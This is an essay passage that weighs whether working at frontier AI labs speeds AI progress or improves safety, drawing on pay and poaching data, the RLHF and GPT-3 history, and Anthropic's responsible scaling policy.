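Kuhn had also raised the difficulty of modelling as an objection, but Paul thought it proved less than Kuhn supposed. Even if nobody can tell what an employer would do, he thought, it doesn't follow that each recruit means one more person doing the work. He thought people should start with the estimate from supply and demand and abandon it only if they know something specific about the employer.

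### What pay, growth and poaching show

The labs pay as if talent were scarce. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and gave them about $3.1 million each on average in pay, shares and benefits, roughly twice as much as the year before, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). That average includes people in sales and government affairs, so leading researchers presumably received more. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* puts the average share award across the whole company at $1.5 million in 2025.

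Both outlets attribute the rise to Meta, which began aggressively recruiting researchers from its rivals in 2025. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed this, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said he had received no such bonus. The most extreme case may be Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's foundation models team, which builds the large general models that products are built on. Meta reportedly offered him more than $200 million over several years (이, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*).

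But high pay doesn't prove that a lab would leave a post empty if one person declined it. Economists have long known that employers may pay above the market rate to keep staff loyal. More people then want the jobs than there are posts, and another applicant doesn't create a new one. A lab that fears poaching has good reason to pay this way. The essayist 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, adds that companies set a star's pay by what they would lose if a competitor hired him. On this account, part of a $10 million package is for keeping him away from competitors. A lab may value that highly even if the field advances at the same speed wherever he works.

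The number of applicants per post would help show whether someone else would fill the job only if it excluded people the lab would never hire. A lab with 1,000 applicants, only five of them good, may be as short of staff as a lab with ten applicants. 80,000 Hours mentions that many people apply but gives no figure.

Growth in headcount is also ambiguous evidence about whether someone else would fill the job. Anthropic's rapid expansion is consistent with hiring every good enough candidate, whereas OpenAI planned its growth around a target. If a company can reach its hiring target, the next candidate takes the place of anyone who declines, but if it would fall short for lack of good candidates, each refusal leaves it one person smaller.

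Meta's figures can also support either view. According to People in AI's count, which 宁 reports, the company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. It evidently could find hundreds of replacements, but its research staff still shrank slightly, so even its famous pay offers didn't attract as many people as it wanted. By the same count, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and their median time at the company was only 0.8 years. This short tenure doesn't show that they leave quickly, because if a staff grows by 150% in a year and nobody quits, 60% of them will have been there for less than a year.

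Much of the recruitment moves people between labs. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, reports that about 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in a year, and cites an estimate by the analytics firm SignalFire that engineers were eight times as likely to go from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. In June 2026, Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known scientists within three days, when John Jumper joined Anthropic and Noam Shazeer joined OpenAI. An experienced candidate whom one frontier lab rejects therefore has a fair chance of working at another. For such people, the field as a whole comes closer than any single lab to hiring everyone who meets a given standard.

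### Junior engineers

A junior engineer with general skills is probably the easiest to replace. Many software engineers could learn to do her job, and few would need much persuading because the labs pay much more than most employers. The supply of such engineers is therefore likely to respond strongly to pay. In the economic model, she adds less than half a job. If she adds between 0.2 and 0.5 of a job, her contribution in the capabilities example is between 0.4 and 0.7 units, provided that the people she displaces take jobs outside the frontier labs.

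Lower-level roles show signs of scarcity too. The consultancy Bain expects American employers to want more than 1.3 million AI workers in 2027 and to find fewer than 645,000. But the forecast covers AI jobs of every kind, and the richest employers get first pick, so a national shortage could leave banks and hospitals without engineers while frontier labs had plenty.

Better evidence comes from China, where the leading companies now compete for doctoral students. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, interns with the most valuable specialities can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan (roughly $700 to $850) a day, whereas two years earlier the average doctoral intern earned about 10,000 yuan a month. Rank-and-file algorithm researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year, double what they accepted a year ago. So being junior does not by itself make someone replaceable, because new graduates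 who have trained large models may be scarcer than experienced web engineers.

### Senior researchers

The best-known claim about senior researchers is that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to build a leading AI model. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist recalls once hearing this from an unnamed "accomplished technologist" and adds that the number has since grown. The figure is anecdotal, and it cannot cover everyone whose work matters, because Meta alone hired more than 700 research scientists in a year.

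Recruiters give larger numbers. One told 이 that 1,000 or at most 2,000 people worldwide can develop and deploy a foundation model. Another told 智能涌现 that about 200 people in China can lead a large pretraining project. The two were counting different skills, and both make their living from the scarcity of talent. Still, their estimates and the pay offers both suggest that very few people can lead the work, even though thousands contribute to it.

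These people are scarce largely because they have experience that nobody has written down. Researchers call it a recipe, and it covers how large to make the model, what mixture of data to feed it, and which promising ideas failed. Only a few companies have enough chips for anyone to learn this by trial and error, and a single failed attempt can be very expensive. A lab that loses such a person can fill the post without replacing the knowledge. After Pang left Apple, the company promoted Zhifeng Chen from Pang's team and put several managers between Chen and the researchers, but more of the team left. Apple lost about a dozen leading AI researchers and engineers during 2025, and Pang's core team had numbered only 50 to 60 people.

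The counterfactual impact of hiring a senior person depends more on where she comes from than on who would otherwise get the job. If a professor leaves her university for a lab, the lab has less need to poach a researcher from a competitor. That researcher stays where he is, and the field gains nearly everything she does. Four leading AI companies have taken more than 80 professors from American universities in recent years, by The Atlantic's count, which 钟 cites. But when a researcher moves from one frontier lab to another, the field gains little beyond the knowledge she brings. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had helped to found, in July 2026. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), there were reports two days later that she would lead OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself. If she had declined, OpenAI would probably have looked for someone at another AI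 company.

The argument that someone else would do the job anyway is a weak defense for a senior capabilities researcher who joins a lab from outside the industry. She is hard to replace at her lab, and anyone she displaces is likely to continue the same work elsewhere in the industry. How much harm she does still depends on how much one researcher advances AI.

### Safety specialists

80,000 Hours thinks safety roles can be very hard to fill, because they may require years of experience and a detailed understanding of both the risks and the technology. There is little evidence from the labs' own recruitment. OpenAI's advertisement for an alignment researcher is two years old, which might mean that the company could not find anyone suitable, but it could also be hiring several researchers over time through the same advertisement.

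When Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI gained an experienced safety employee and Anthropic lost one. If a qualified person from government had become OpenAI's head of preparedness instead, Scandinaro might have stayed at Anthropic, and OpenAI would still have filled the job. When specialists are this scarce, an outsider who joins one lab may also benefit another, which keeps an employee it would otherwise have lost.

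A safety-motivated employee's counterfactual impact depends heavily on how much their replacement would care about catastrophe. People who defend lab jobs usually assume that the replacement would care less. 新智元 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned staff that more and more people join for the money and not the mission. This gives the assumption some support, but he was talking about recruits in general, and people who apply to test models for dangerous capabilities are more likely to worry about those dangers than people who apply for sales jobs. In a Brookings publication, a venture capitalist who has known many lab employees expects that when people resign because they cannot change their company's direction, others will take their place, "often with similar ideas".

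Who would fill the job otherwise probably varies between labs. At Anthropic, which safety-motivated people have long favoured, the runner-up for a safety role may be nearly as worried about AI risk as the person hired, and may go on to do useful safety work elsewhere. At the careless lab Buck Shlegeris imagines, there may be no suitable runner-up. If managers there don't much want a safety team, they may drop the post if their preferred candidate refuses. In that case, by accepting, she would add all of her 1.2 units, minus whatever good she would have done elsewhere.

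In 2015, 80,000 Hours suggested that applicants ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. An engineer asked by a lab to build tests for dangerous capabilities could ask the hiring manager this, along with how long the post has been open and where the last person who declined it went. The manager has an incentive to tell her that she is indispensable, so she should give that claim less weight than the answers to the other two questions.

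## How much these employees have sped AI up

A lab may struggle to replace someone whose work barely changes the pace of the whole field. In the survey by 80,000 Hours, Expert 8 estimated that one more researcher might enlarge the field by only 1/6,000, based on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### The average hire

If all researchers contribute equally and progress is proportional to their number, one more person speeds the field up by that fraction. Over a year, which has 8,760 hours, this adds about an hour and a half of progress. If she stays for three years, she brings powerful AI forward by four or five hours.

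That estimate may be too low, because many NeurIPS authors do work that has little to do with the most capable models. If only 1,000 people are responsible for advances at the frontier, one more adds about 9 hours of progress a year. The figure rises to about 3.7 days if only 100 people are responsible, although a new hire will rarely be in a group that small. All these figures shrink if someone else would have done most of the same work.

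They also assume that 1% more researchers produce 1% more progress, which probably overstates the effect of adding people. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and someone may already be working on the best ideas. A new researcher also needs chips for her experiments, and if the lab has none to spare, a colleague has to wait. If progress speeds up by *r*% when the number of researchers rises by 1%, one person among *N* adds *r*/*N* of a year of progress for each year she works.

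| People who set the pace | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.5 hours | 44 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 1.8 days | 18 hours |

The value of *r* depends partly on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they can, for example by finding methods that need smaller experiments, a newcomer is still useful when chips are scarce. But if every promising idea needs a huge test run, she mostly adds to the wait for computing power. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data from four leading labs and got opposite results. In their baseline model, labour and computing power substitute easily for each other. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of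 the other.

A lab's budget gives another rough estimate of *r*. A company that spends sensibly will keep hiring until an extra dollar spent on researchers yields as much progress as an extra dollar spent on computing. Under standard economic assumptions, *r* then equals the share of the research budget spent on researchers. If a lab spent $5 billion on researchers and $10 billion on computing for research (invented figures), *r* would be a third, and one researcher out of 1,000 would add about three hours of progress a year.

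Expert 8's conclusion therefore still holds after a good deal of adjustment, at least for an ordinary researcher. It is less secure for an exceptional one. The brilliant idea that Expert 11 imagined would speed AI up by six months, about fifty times what an average member of a field of 100 adds in a year.

### One person's share of safety work

An alignment researcher can also argue that she adds proportionally more to safety than she accidentally adds to capabilities. Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, a few months after he left OpenAI, where he had led alignment work on language models. He said that he was not trying to push AI forward, and that even if he tried full-time, he would be a small part of that effort. He said he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI arrived too early.

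One more safety employee would increase the safety workforce by about 1/373 and the total workforce by less than 1/11,000, based on Glass.ai's count of lab staff. Even if half of her work helped capabilities as much as an average employee's does, she would still contribute proportionally about sixty times as much to safety as to capabilities.

Speeding up capabilities by 1% might do more harm than speeding up safety by 1% does good, so comparing proportions does not settle whether she does more good than harm. The argument also assumes that her research helps with safety at all, as Christiano acknowledged. He felt comfortable about the balance unless alignment work wasn't really helping much, in which case he would have better reasons to stop doing it. The argument does not apply to someone in a capabilities role, who makes up none of the safety workforce.

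Another participant in the session, apparently the alignment researcher Beth Barnes, thought Christiano was underestimating people like himself. If people who worry about AI safety are broadly right, she reasoned, they are also right about "some important things about how AI development will go" that other researchers get wrong, so they might contribute much more than their share of the field. She accepted his general point but thought he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to others.

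Suppose 20 of a field's 1,000 researchers correctly expect one neglected method to work. They make up 2% of the field, but if the method turns out to drive half of all progress and nobody else would have tried it for years, their contribution in those years is far greater than 2%. An average based on headcount misses most of this effect.

When asked to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world, Christiano listed five explanations, roughly in order of plausibility. The last was that what he called alignment had significantly hastened the arrival of dangerous AI. He was sceptical that people often change the world a great deal by accident, since doing so on purpose usually takes so much effort. Over the next two years, a method he had helped to develop went into the best-known AI product in the world, which tested that belief.

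### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

To train a chatbot with RLHF, developers ask people to compare different answers to the same request. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The main alternative is supervised training, in which the chatbot learns to imitate good answers that people have written or selected.

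Several of the people who developed RLHF for language models at OpenAI wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on it from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI involve people judging what a model does and training the model on those judgements. He expected this to run into trouble once people could no longer judge the results, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical for more mundane reasons, such as cost, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties. Christiano wanted a working version so that researchers could study how it fails and develop something better.

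He had written about the idea in 2015 and started on it full-time when he joined OpenAI in 2017. He first considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive), persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. That project did surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models, which Alec Radford helped build, did not look promising enough to expand.

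Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in the same year, intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it. In 2018 he put together a larger team to apply RLHF to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and he and his colleagues improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe eventually led the work to apply it in products, which produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Christiano thinks a team under John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, built it.

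Safety-motivated staff did much of the work that turned RLHF from an idea into something a company could sell. This does not show how much their work sped AI up, because another method might have worked nearly as well, or another team might have done the same soon afterwards.

### The argument over RLHF's effect

In the same essay, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. A 0.3% speedup is also what one person would have contributed in a field of about 330 equally productive people, a size between the two smallest fields in the table.

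He considered speeding AI up by a few days a small downside. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. As RLHF became more valuable, others also became more certain to adopt it. Expert 6 in the survey said that aligning a language model makes it more useful without giving the underlying model a much better understanding of the world.

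*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* prompted a long dispute in the comments. The main critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled that Christiano called RLHF commercially unimportant weeks after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he guessed this amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities.

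Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because OpenAI trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try. He added that people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and he thought they would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared. He believed supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic argued that writing good examples for the model to imitate would have been much more laborious, and that it would have been harder to stop the chatbot from saying controversial things, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were much weaker.

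Comparing two models that OpenAI had sold might have shown how much RLHF improves on imitation. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 by RLHF, using a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. Another person had tried text-davinci-002 in several small conversational tests and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI might have used different data for the two models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

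Microsoft accidentally provided another test in February 2023, when its Bing search engine introduced a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became hostile towards some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with supervised training to imitate examples, the next best technique after RLHF. The critic called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF. If Gwern was right, Sydney is evidence that imitation was not yet an adequate substitute for RLHF. But it is only one product, and Microsoft may have done the supervised training badly.

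The two sides disagreed less about amounts. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, using a very broad definition that included spending inside large technology companies. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that. His opponent, presumably Christiano, was willing to accept this figure and guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

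The critic thought the extra money would speed up AGI by more than the estimated one or two weeks, because much of it would go directly towards AGI. He guessed that each dollar would have three to five times the effect of an ordinary dollar of AI investment, which gives a speedup of three to ten weeks. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the investment figures would imply.

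Christiano's broader objection to claims of this kind was that if ChatGPT, the original GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's willingness to invest are all credited with huge effects, those effects may add up to far more than the change that needs explaining. A reader defended the critic by arguing that independent influences combine through the squares of their sizes, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, as many as 100 separate influences could each shift it by $10 billion. This shows only that the critic's figure was possible.

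### How soon others would have used human feedback

The critic also recalled that people who worked on RLHF had earlier argued to him that it might well not happen without them. If that earned them credit for its safety benefits, they could not dismiss its effect on capabilities by saying that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to do it eventually, and that doing it sooner was valuable. His position is consistent, but it also means that his team may have brought forward the commercial benefits by about as much as the safety benefits.

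Nobody knows how many months that was. The critic noted that apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF process before ChatGPT. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which if anything strengthens his argument. Christiano thought Schulman would have done this or something equally good, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. The critic thought Schulman was also safety-motivated and might not have worked on RLHF if somebody had forcefully argued that it would remove a commercial obstacle.

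How much these employees sped AI up depends on how many of them we imagine refusing the work. If Christiano alone had declined to work on RLHF, Irving or Schulman could have carried on, probably with a delay of months. If everyone at OpenAI who worried about catastrophe had declined, the delay might have been much longer. The shorter delay is the relevant one for an applicant estimating her own effect, and the longer one for a critic judging the safety community as a whole.

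Both sides may also have overlooked RLHF's possible contribution to reasoning models, which became clearer later. Labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning, and some of the tools and experience OpenAI's staff gained from RLHF presumably helped with this. Christiano's team had to build substantial infrastructure for working with large language models. If that gave OpenAI a head start on reasoning models, his estimate of a few days is too low.

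### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws

People who later founded Anthropic were more central to the decision to build much larger models than to RLHF. That decision changed what the models could do, whereas RLHF makes an existing model more useful.

Safety-motivated employees did not start the line of research that led to large language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, in 2017 for ordinary language tasks. Radford then introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI, and a commenter in the RLHF discussion pointed out that his reasons had nothing to do with alignment. The GPT-2 paper followed in 2019, and only one of its six authors, Dario Amodei, went on to found Anthropic.

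By January 2020 the future founders had become more prominent. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei were four of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that a language model's error is proportional to *n*<sup>−0.076</sup>, where *n* is its number of parameters, or adjustable values, as long as data and computing power do not run short. Doubling *n* therefore reduces the error by about 5%, and multiplying it by ten reduces it by about 16%.

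Because this improvement was regular, a company deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on a much larger model could now estimate in advance how much better the model would be at predicting text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Six of the paper's 31 authors later co-founded Anthropic: Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Amodei designed and led the research, and Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would continue to improve. Brown and Mann helped to build the software that trained GPT-3.

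It is reasonable to count at least some of the work on GPT-3 as acceleration by safety-motivated staff. Amodei had already published research on AI safety, and Anthropic's founders later presented their new company as a safety effort. Those who worked on GPT-3 may have had several motives, though, and an author list doesn't show what they were.

Others would certainly have built large language models eventually. In February 2020, Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of GPT-3, which came out three months later. Google had the chips, the data and the people who had invented the transformer, but at first chose not to scale up language models aggressively. Several companies built models of GPT-3's size within about two years, but they had already seen GPT-3, so this doesn't show when they would have done so without it. If nobody at OpenAI had pushed for scaling,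 a delay of at least several months seems likely, and two years would not be surprising.

Some of that delay would have disappeared later. Chips would have kept improving, so a company that started late could have caught up quickly once it saw how well scaling worked. One writer imagines a history in which nobody worried about AI safety and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Companies discover the value of scaling years later, but the models they build in 2027 would have come out around the same time in our history, and those models have hardly any safeguards. The writer admits that the story is not evidence, but it illustrates why bringing GPT-3 forward by a year need not bring AGI forward by a year.

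Suppose the work on GPT-3 and scaling laws brought AGI forward by six months after allowing for this catching up. That averages about six days for each of GPT-3's 31 authors, more than Christiano's estimate for his whole time at OpenAI. But the average is misleading, because whoever persuaded the company to try may have been necessary for the whole effect, while an engineer who joined a project already under way may have sped it up by only a few days. People's effects can also overlap. If Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, could each have persuaded the company alone, neither was essential, although together they mattered a great deal.

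### Anthropic and the race

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021. At first their departure may have slowed capabilities research, because OpenAI lost several of its most experienced people and they had to start again elsewhere. Over time it gave the field another well-funded competitor. An estimate of Anthropic's effect has to subtract what the founders would have done if they had stayed at OpenAI, where they might well have built larger models.

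Anthropic initially tried not to draw attention to its progress. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and, in Anthropic's view, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. An earlier release might have started the rush into chatbots several months before ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by an estimated one to four weeks. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed AGI by less than that, because it only postponed the rush.

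A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version beat competing models on most common tests. Some people in AI safety objected that Anthropic's leaders had privately assured them the company would not push the frontier. Others had understood only that it would avoid doing much to speed up the race. No public written promise has come to light, so it is hard to say that Anthropic broke one. But applicants and supporters who relied on the private assurances could reasonably complain, because they may have thought capabilities work there would only keep the company near the frontier.

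Anthropic is now at the frontier. At the end of September 2026, its Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the model performance index kept by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on some other measures. Someone who takes a capabilities role at Anthropic should therefore expect to help advance the frontier, whatever the company's founders once intended.

It is harder to tell how much one lab's progress speeds up the rest of the industry. It may spur rivals on, but OpenAI and Google would be competing with each other anyway. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, one criticism of the AI safety movement was that it had supported leading AGI companies and so contributed to a race. The interviewees are not a representative sample and include nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation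 that has long warned about AI, so the interviews may understate how common this criticism is.

### Barnes's comment in hindsight

Barnes wrote her 2021 reply to Christiano before Anthropic had released anything, and people have since treated it as a forecast. One participant in a later discussion thought she had predicted that safety researchers would speed AI up quite a lot, and that her comment "seems to have aged well". Another argued that OpenAI and Anthropic alone produced a huge proportion of the past decade's progress in capabilities and have close ties to safety researchers. On this view, counting only the side effects of alignment papers misses most of the acceleration, because helping to set up a lab also advances capabilities.

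Barnes gave no number or date, so her comment cannot be scored as a forecast. It was also conditional on safety researchers being broadly right about AI, and nobody yet knows whether they are right about the risk of catastrophe. The record supports the narrower claim that a few people who took AGI seriously early on also saw the value of scaling before most of their colleagues, and had far more influence than their numbers would suggest. Already expecting AGI may have made scaling easier to believe in.

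People disagree about whether this will happen again. The participant who thought the comment had aged well also expected newcomers to speed AI up much less than their predecessors did, because the labs now plan for AGI whether or not they join. In 2015 few researchers planned for it, so someone who did could change what a lab worked on. A critic replied that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable and still do not think for themselves about what comes next, so people who do can work out a direction that others will follow. For example, he thought Anthropic caught up from far behind partly because its staff took self-improving AI more seriously than their competitors did.

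That advantage has probably shrunk, since OpenAI now has its own research programme on self-improving AI. An applicant who only shares the labs' beliefs about where AI is heading is therefore unlikely to have the influence that Amodei and Kaplan had in 2020. She might have it if she sees something important that the labs have missed. In that case, what she works on and whom she tells would affect the pace of AI far more than how many hours she works.

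In the same discussion, the critic said he thought Barnes was now underestimating how much METR, the organisation she went on to found, contributes to acceleration, much as Christiano had underestimated his own contribution. METR measures what AI models can do. The critic did not explain how this speeds up AI, but companies might compete on a respected measure of progress, just as they might use the engineer's tests as targets. They could do so whether the tests were built at a lab or at a non-profit.

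### When AI does part of the research

All these estimates assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the progress Claude produces. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure.

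If the figure were a fair measure of progress, and Claude's work could replace a person's, each employee would contribute less because people would now produce only 74% of progress. Each of 1,000 researchers would then add about six and a half hours to a year's progress instead of nearly nine. If Claude's share reached 90%, each would add less than an hour.

People may become more important as AI gets faster if their part of the work is the bottleneck. For example, a project might take 100 days, with 74 spent on human decisions and 26 on tasks that Claude performs. If Claude becomes fast enough to do its part in one day, the project takes 75 days, 74 of which are still spent on human decisions. Someone who cuts the time for those decisions by 10% would then shorten the project by almost 10%, compared with 7.4% before Claude got faster. A researcher who can direct many copies of Claude at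 once may also get far more done than she could alone.

Whether tools like Claude make an employee's effect on the pace of AI smaller or larger probably depends on her job. Claude can increasingly write routine code, so hiring an engineer to do that speeds AI up less than it would have a few years ago. Someone who chooses which experiments get scarce chips may speed it up more than before. If each experiment needs a lot of computing power, the pace may depend mostly on chips, and neither more people nor more copies of Claude will help much until the lab gets more chips.

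Anthropic's rapid hiring suggests that people still matter, although many of its recruits presumably sell or support its products. Automation also changes how much a safety-motivated applicant can contribute. If labs assign most of their automated researchers to capabilities, the few people who can redirect some of that effort to safety become more valuable. If safety research is harder than capabilities research for AI to do or for people to check, capabilities will get further ahead of safety, and one more safety researcher will close less of the gap by herself.

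## Whether safety staff changed policies and release decisions

An employee who speeds up AI a little may still do more good than harm if she gets her lab to behave more safely. People who defend lab jobs often point to the labs' safety policies, their promises of resources for safety research, and the models they have held back. Crediting safety staff with any of these requires knowing what the company did differently, which employees pushed for it, what the company gave up, whether the change lasted, and whether outside pressure explains it just as well. What the company gave up matters because it may make a change that requires little sacrifice merely to look responsible.

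Suppose a safety engineer's tests show that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, and the lab delays its release by a month to add safeguards. If the executives had planned to release it that week, she and the colleagues who backed her changed the decision. If a regulator had already told the lab to wait, her tests did not affect the date, though they may have improved the safeguards. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these happened, because labs announce their decisions but seldom publish the arguments behind them.

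The influence of staff is also hard to separate from the views of the people in charge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on the risks of AI to 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude partly because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. The delay probably cost the company a good deal, and it was under little outside pressure at the time. This is good evidence that safety-motivated founders can hold back a release, but someone applying for an ordinary safety role would not have their power.

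### What Anthropic's policy changed inside the company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, if a model became able to help people with modest resources make biological weapons.

The idea for Anthropic's responsible scaling policy came partly from outside the company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls developing and pitching it with METR in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, largely because the policy pressured them to.

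The classifiers were useful only if other departments cooperated. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers deserved exemptions. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, grounds for asking them to help. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and still has them in place.

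This case does well on the test. The safeguards took staff time and annoyed some customers, no law required them when Anthropic introduced them, and they have lasted. Most of the evidence comes from Karnofsky, who advised the company on the policy and is partly judging his own work. But he is unsure whether the classifiers deserved all the effort, and he does not put novices making such weapons among the most extreme risks.

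He also describes a smaller kind of influence, which came from a report Anthropic published explaining why it thought it met the new standard. When somebody later proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues didn't need a veto to object. They often pointed out that the company would have to explain the decision in its next update.

The effect on security was more mixed. Staff put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it distracted from duller improvements that would have protected against many more threats. Employees also disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by skilled colleagues who were allowed to use the weights. Karnofsky thinks preventing such theft was unrealistic in the time available, and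 that even without the new controls Anthropic would probably have met a standard that excluded it.

In November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The number shows that much ordinary security work had remained to be done. It does not prove that Anthropic had neglected this work, because Amodei considered the number typical of what AI tools now uncover across the industry.

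### Whether other labs copied the policy

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its policy and says that both companies followed "within a few months", although DeepMind took eight. 80,000 Hours says only that the policy "seems to have influenced" them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that another 11 companies have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did.

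The order of events is consistent with OpenAI and DeepMind copying Anthropic, but they may also have responded to the same outside pressure. Karnofsky and METR were promoting such policies to AI developers in general. The British government asked leading labs to set out their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Anthropic's example probably helped by showing that a company could adopt such a policy and remain competitive, but it is much less clear how long OpenAI and DeepMind would have waited without it.

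When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts recruits. If Amodei is right, a candidate can influence a lab by refusing its offer and explaining why.

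The frameworks have also informed laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, so labs covered by these laws can no longer choose to stop publishing them. The laws do much less to specify what the plans must contain, and Karnofsky does not think governments have come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under given circumstances.

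### How the pledge to pause disappeared

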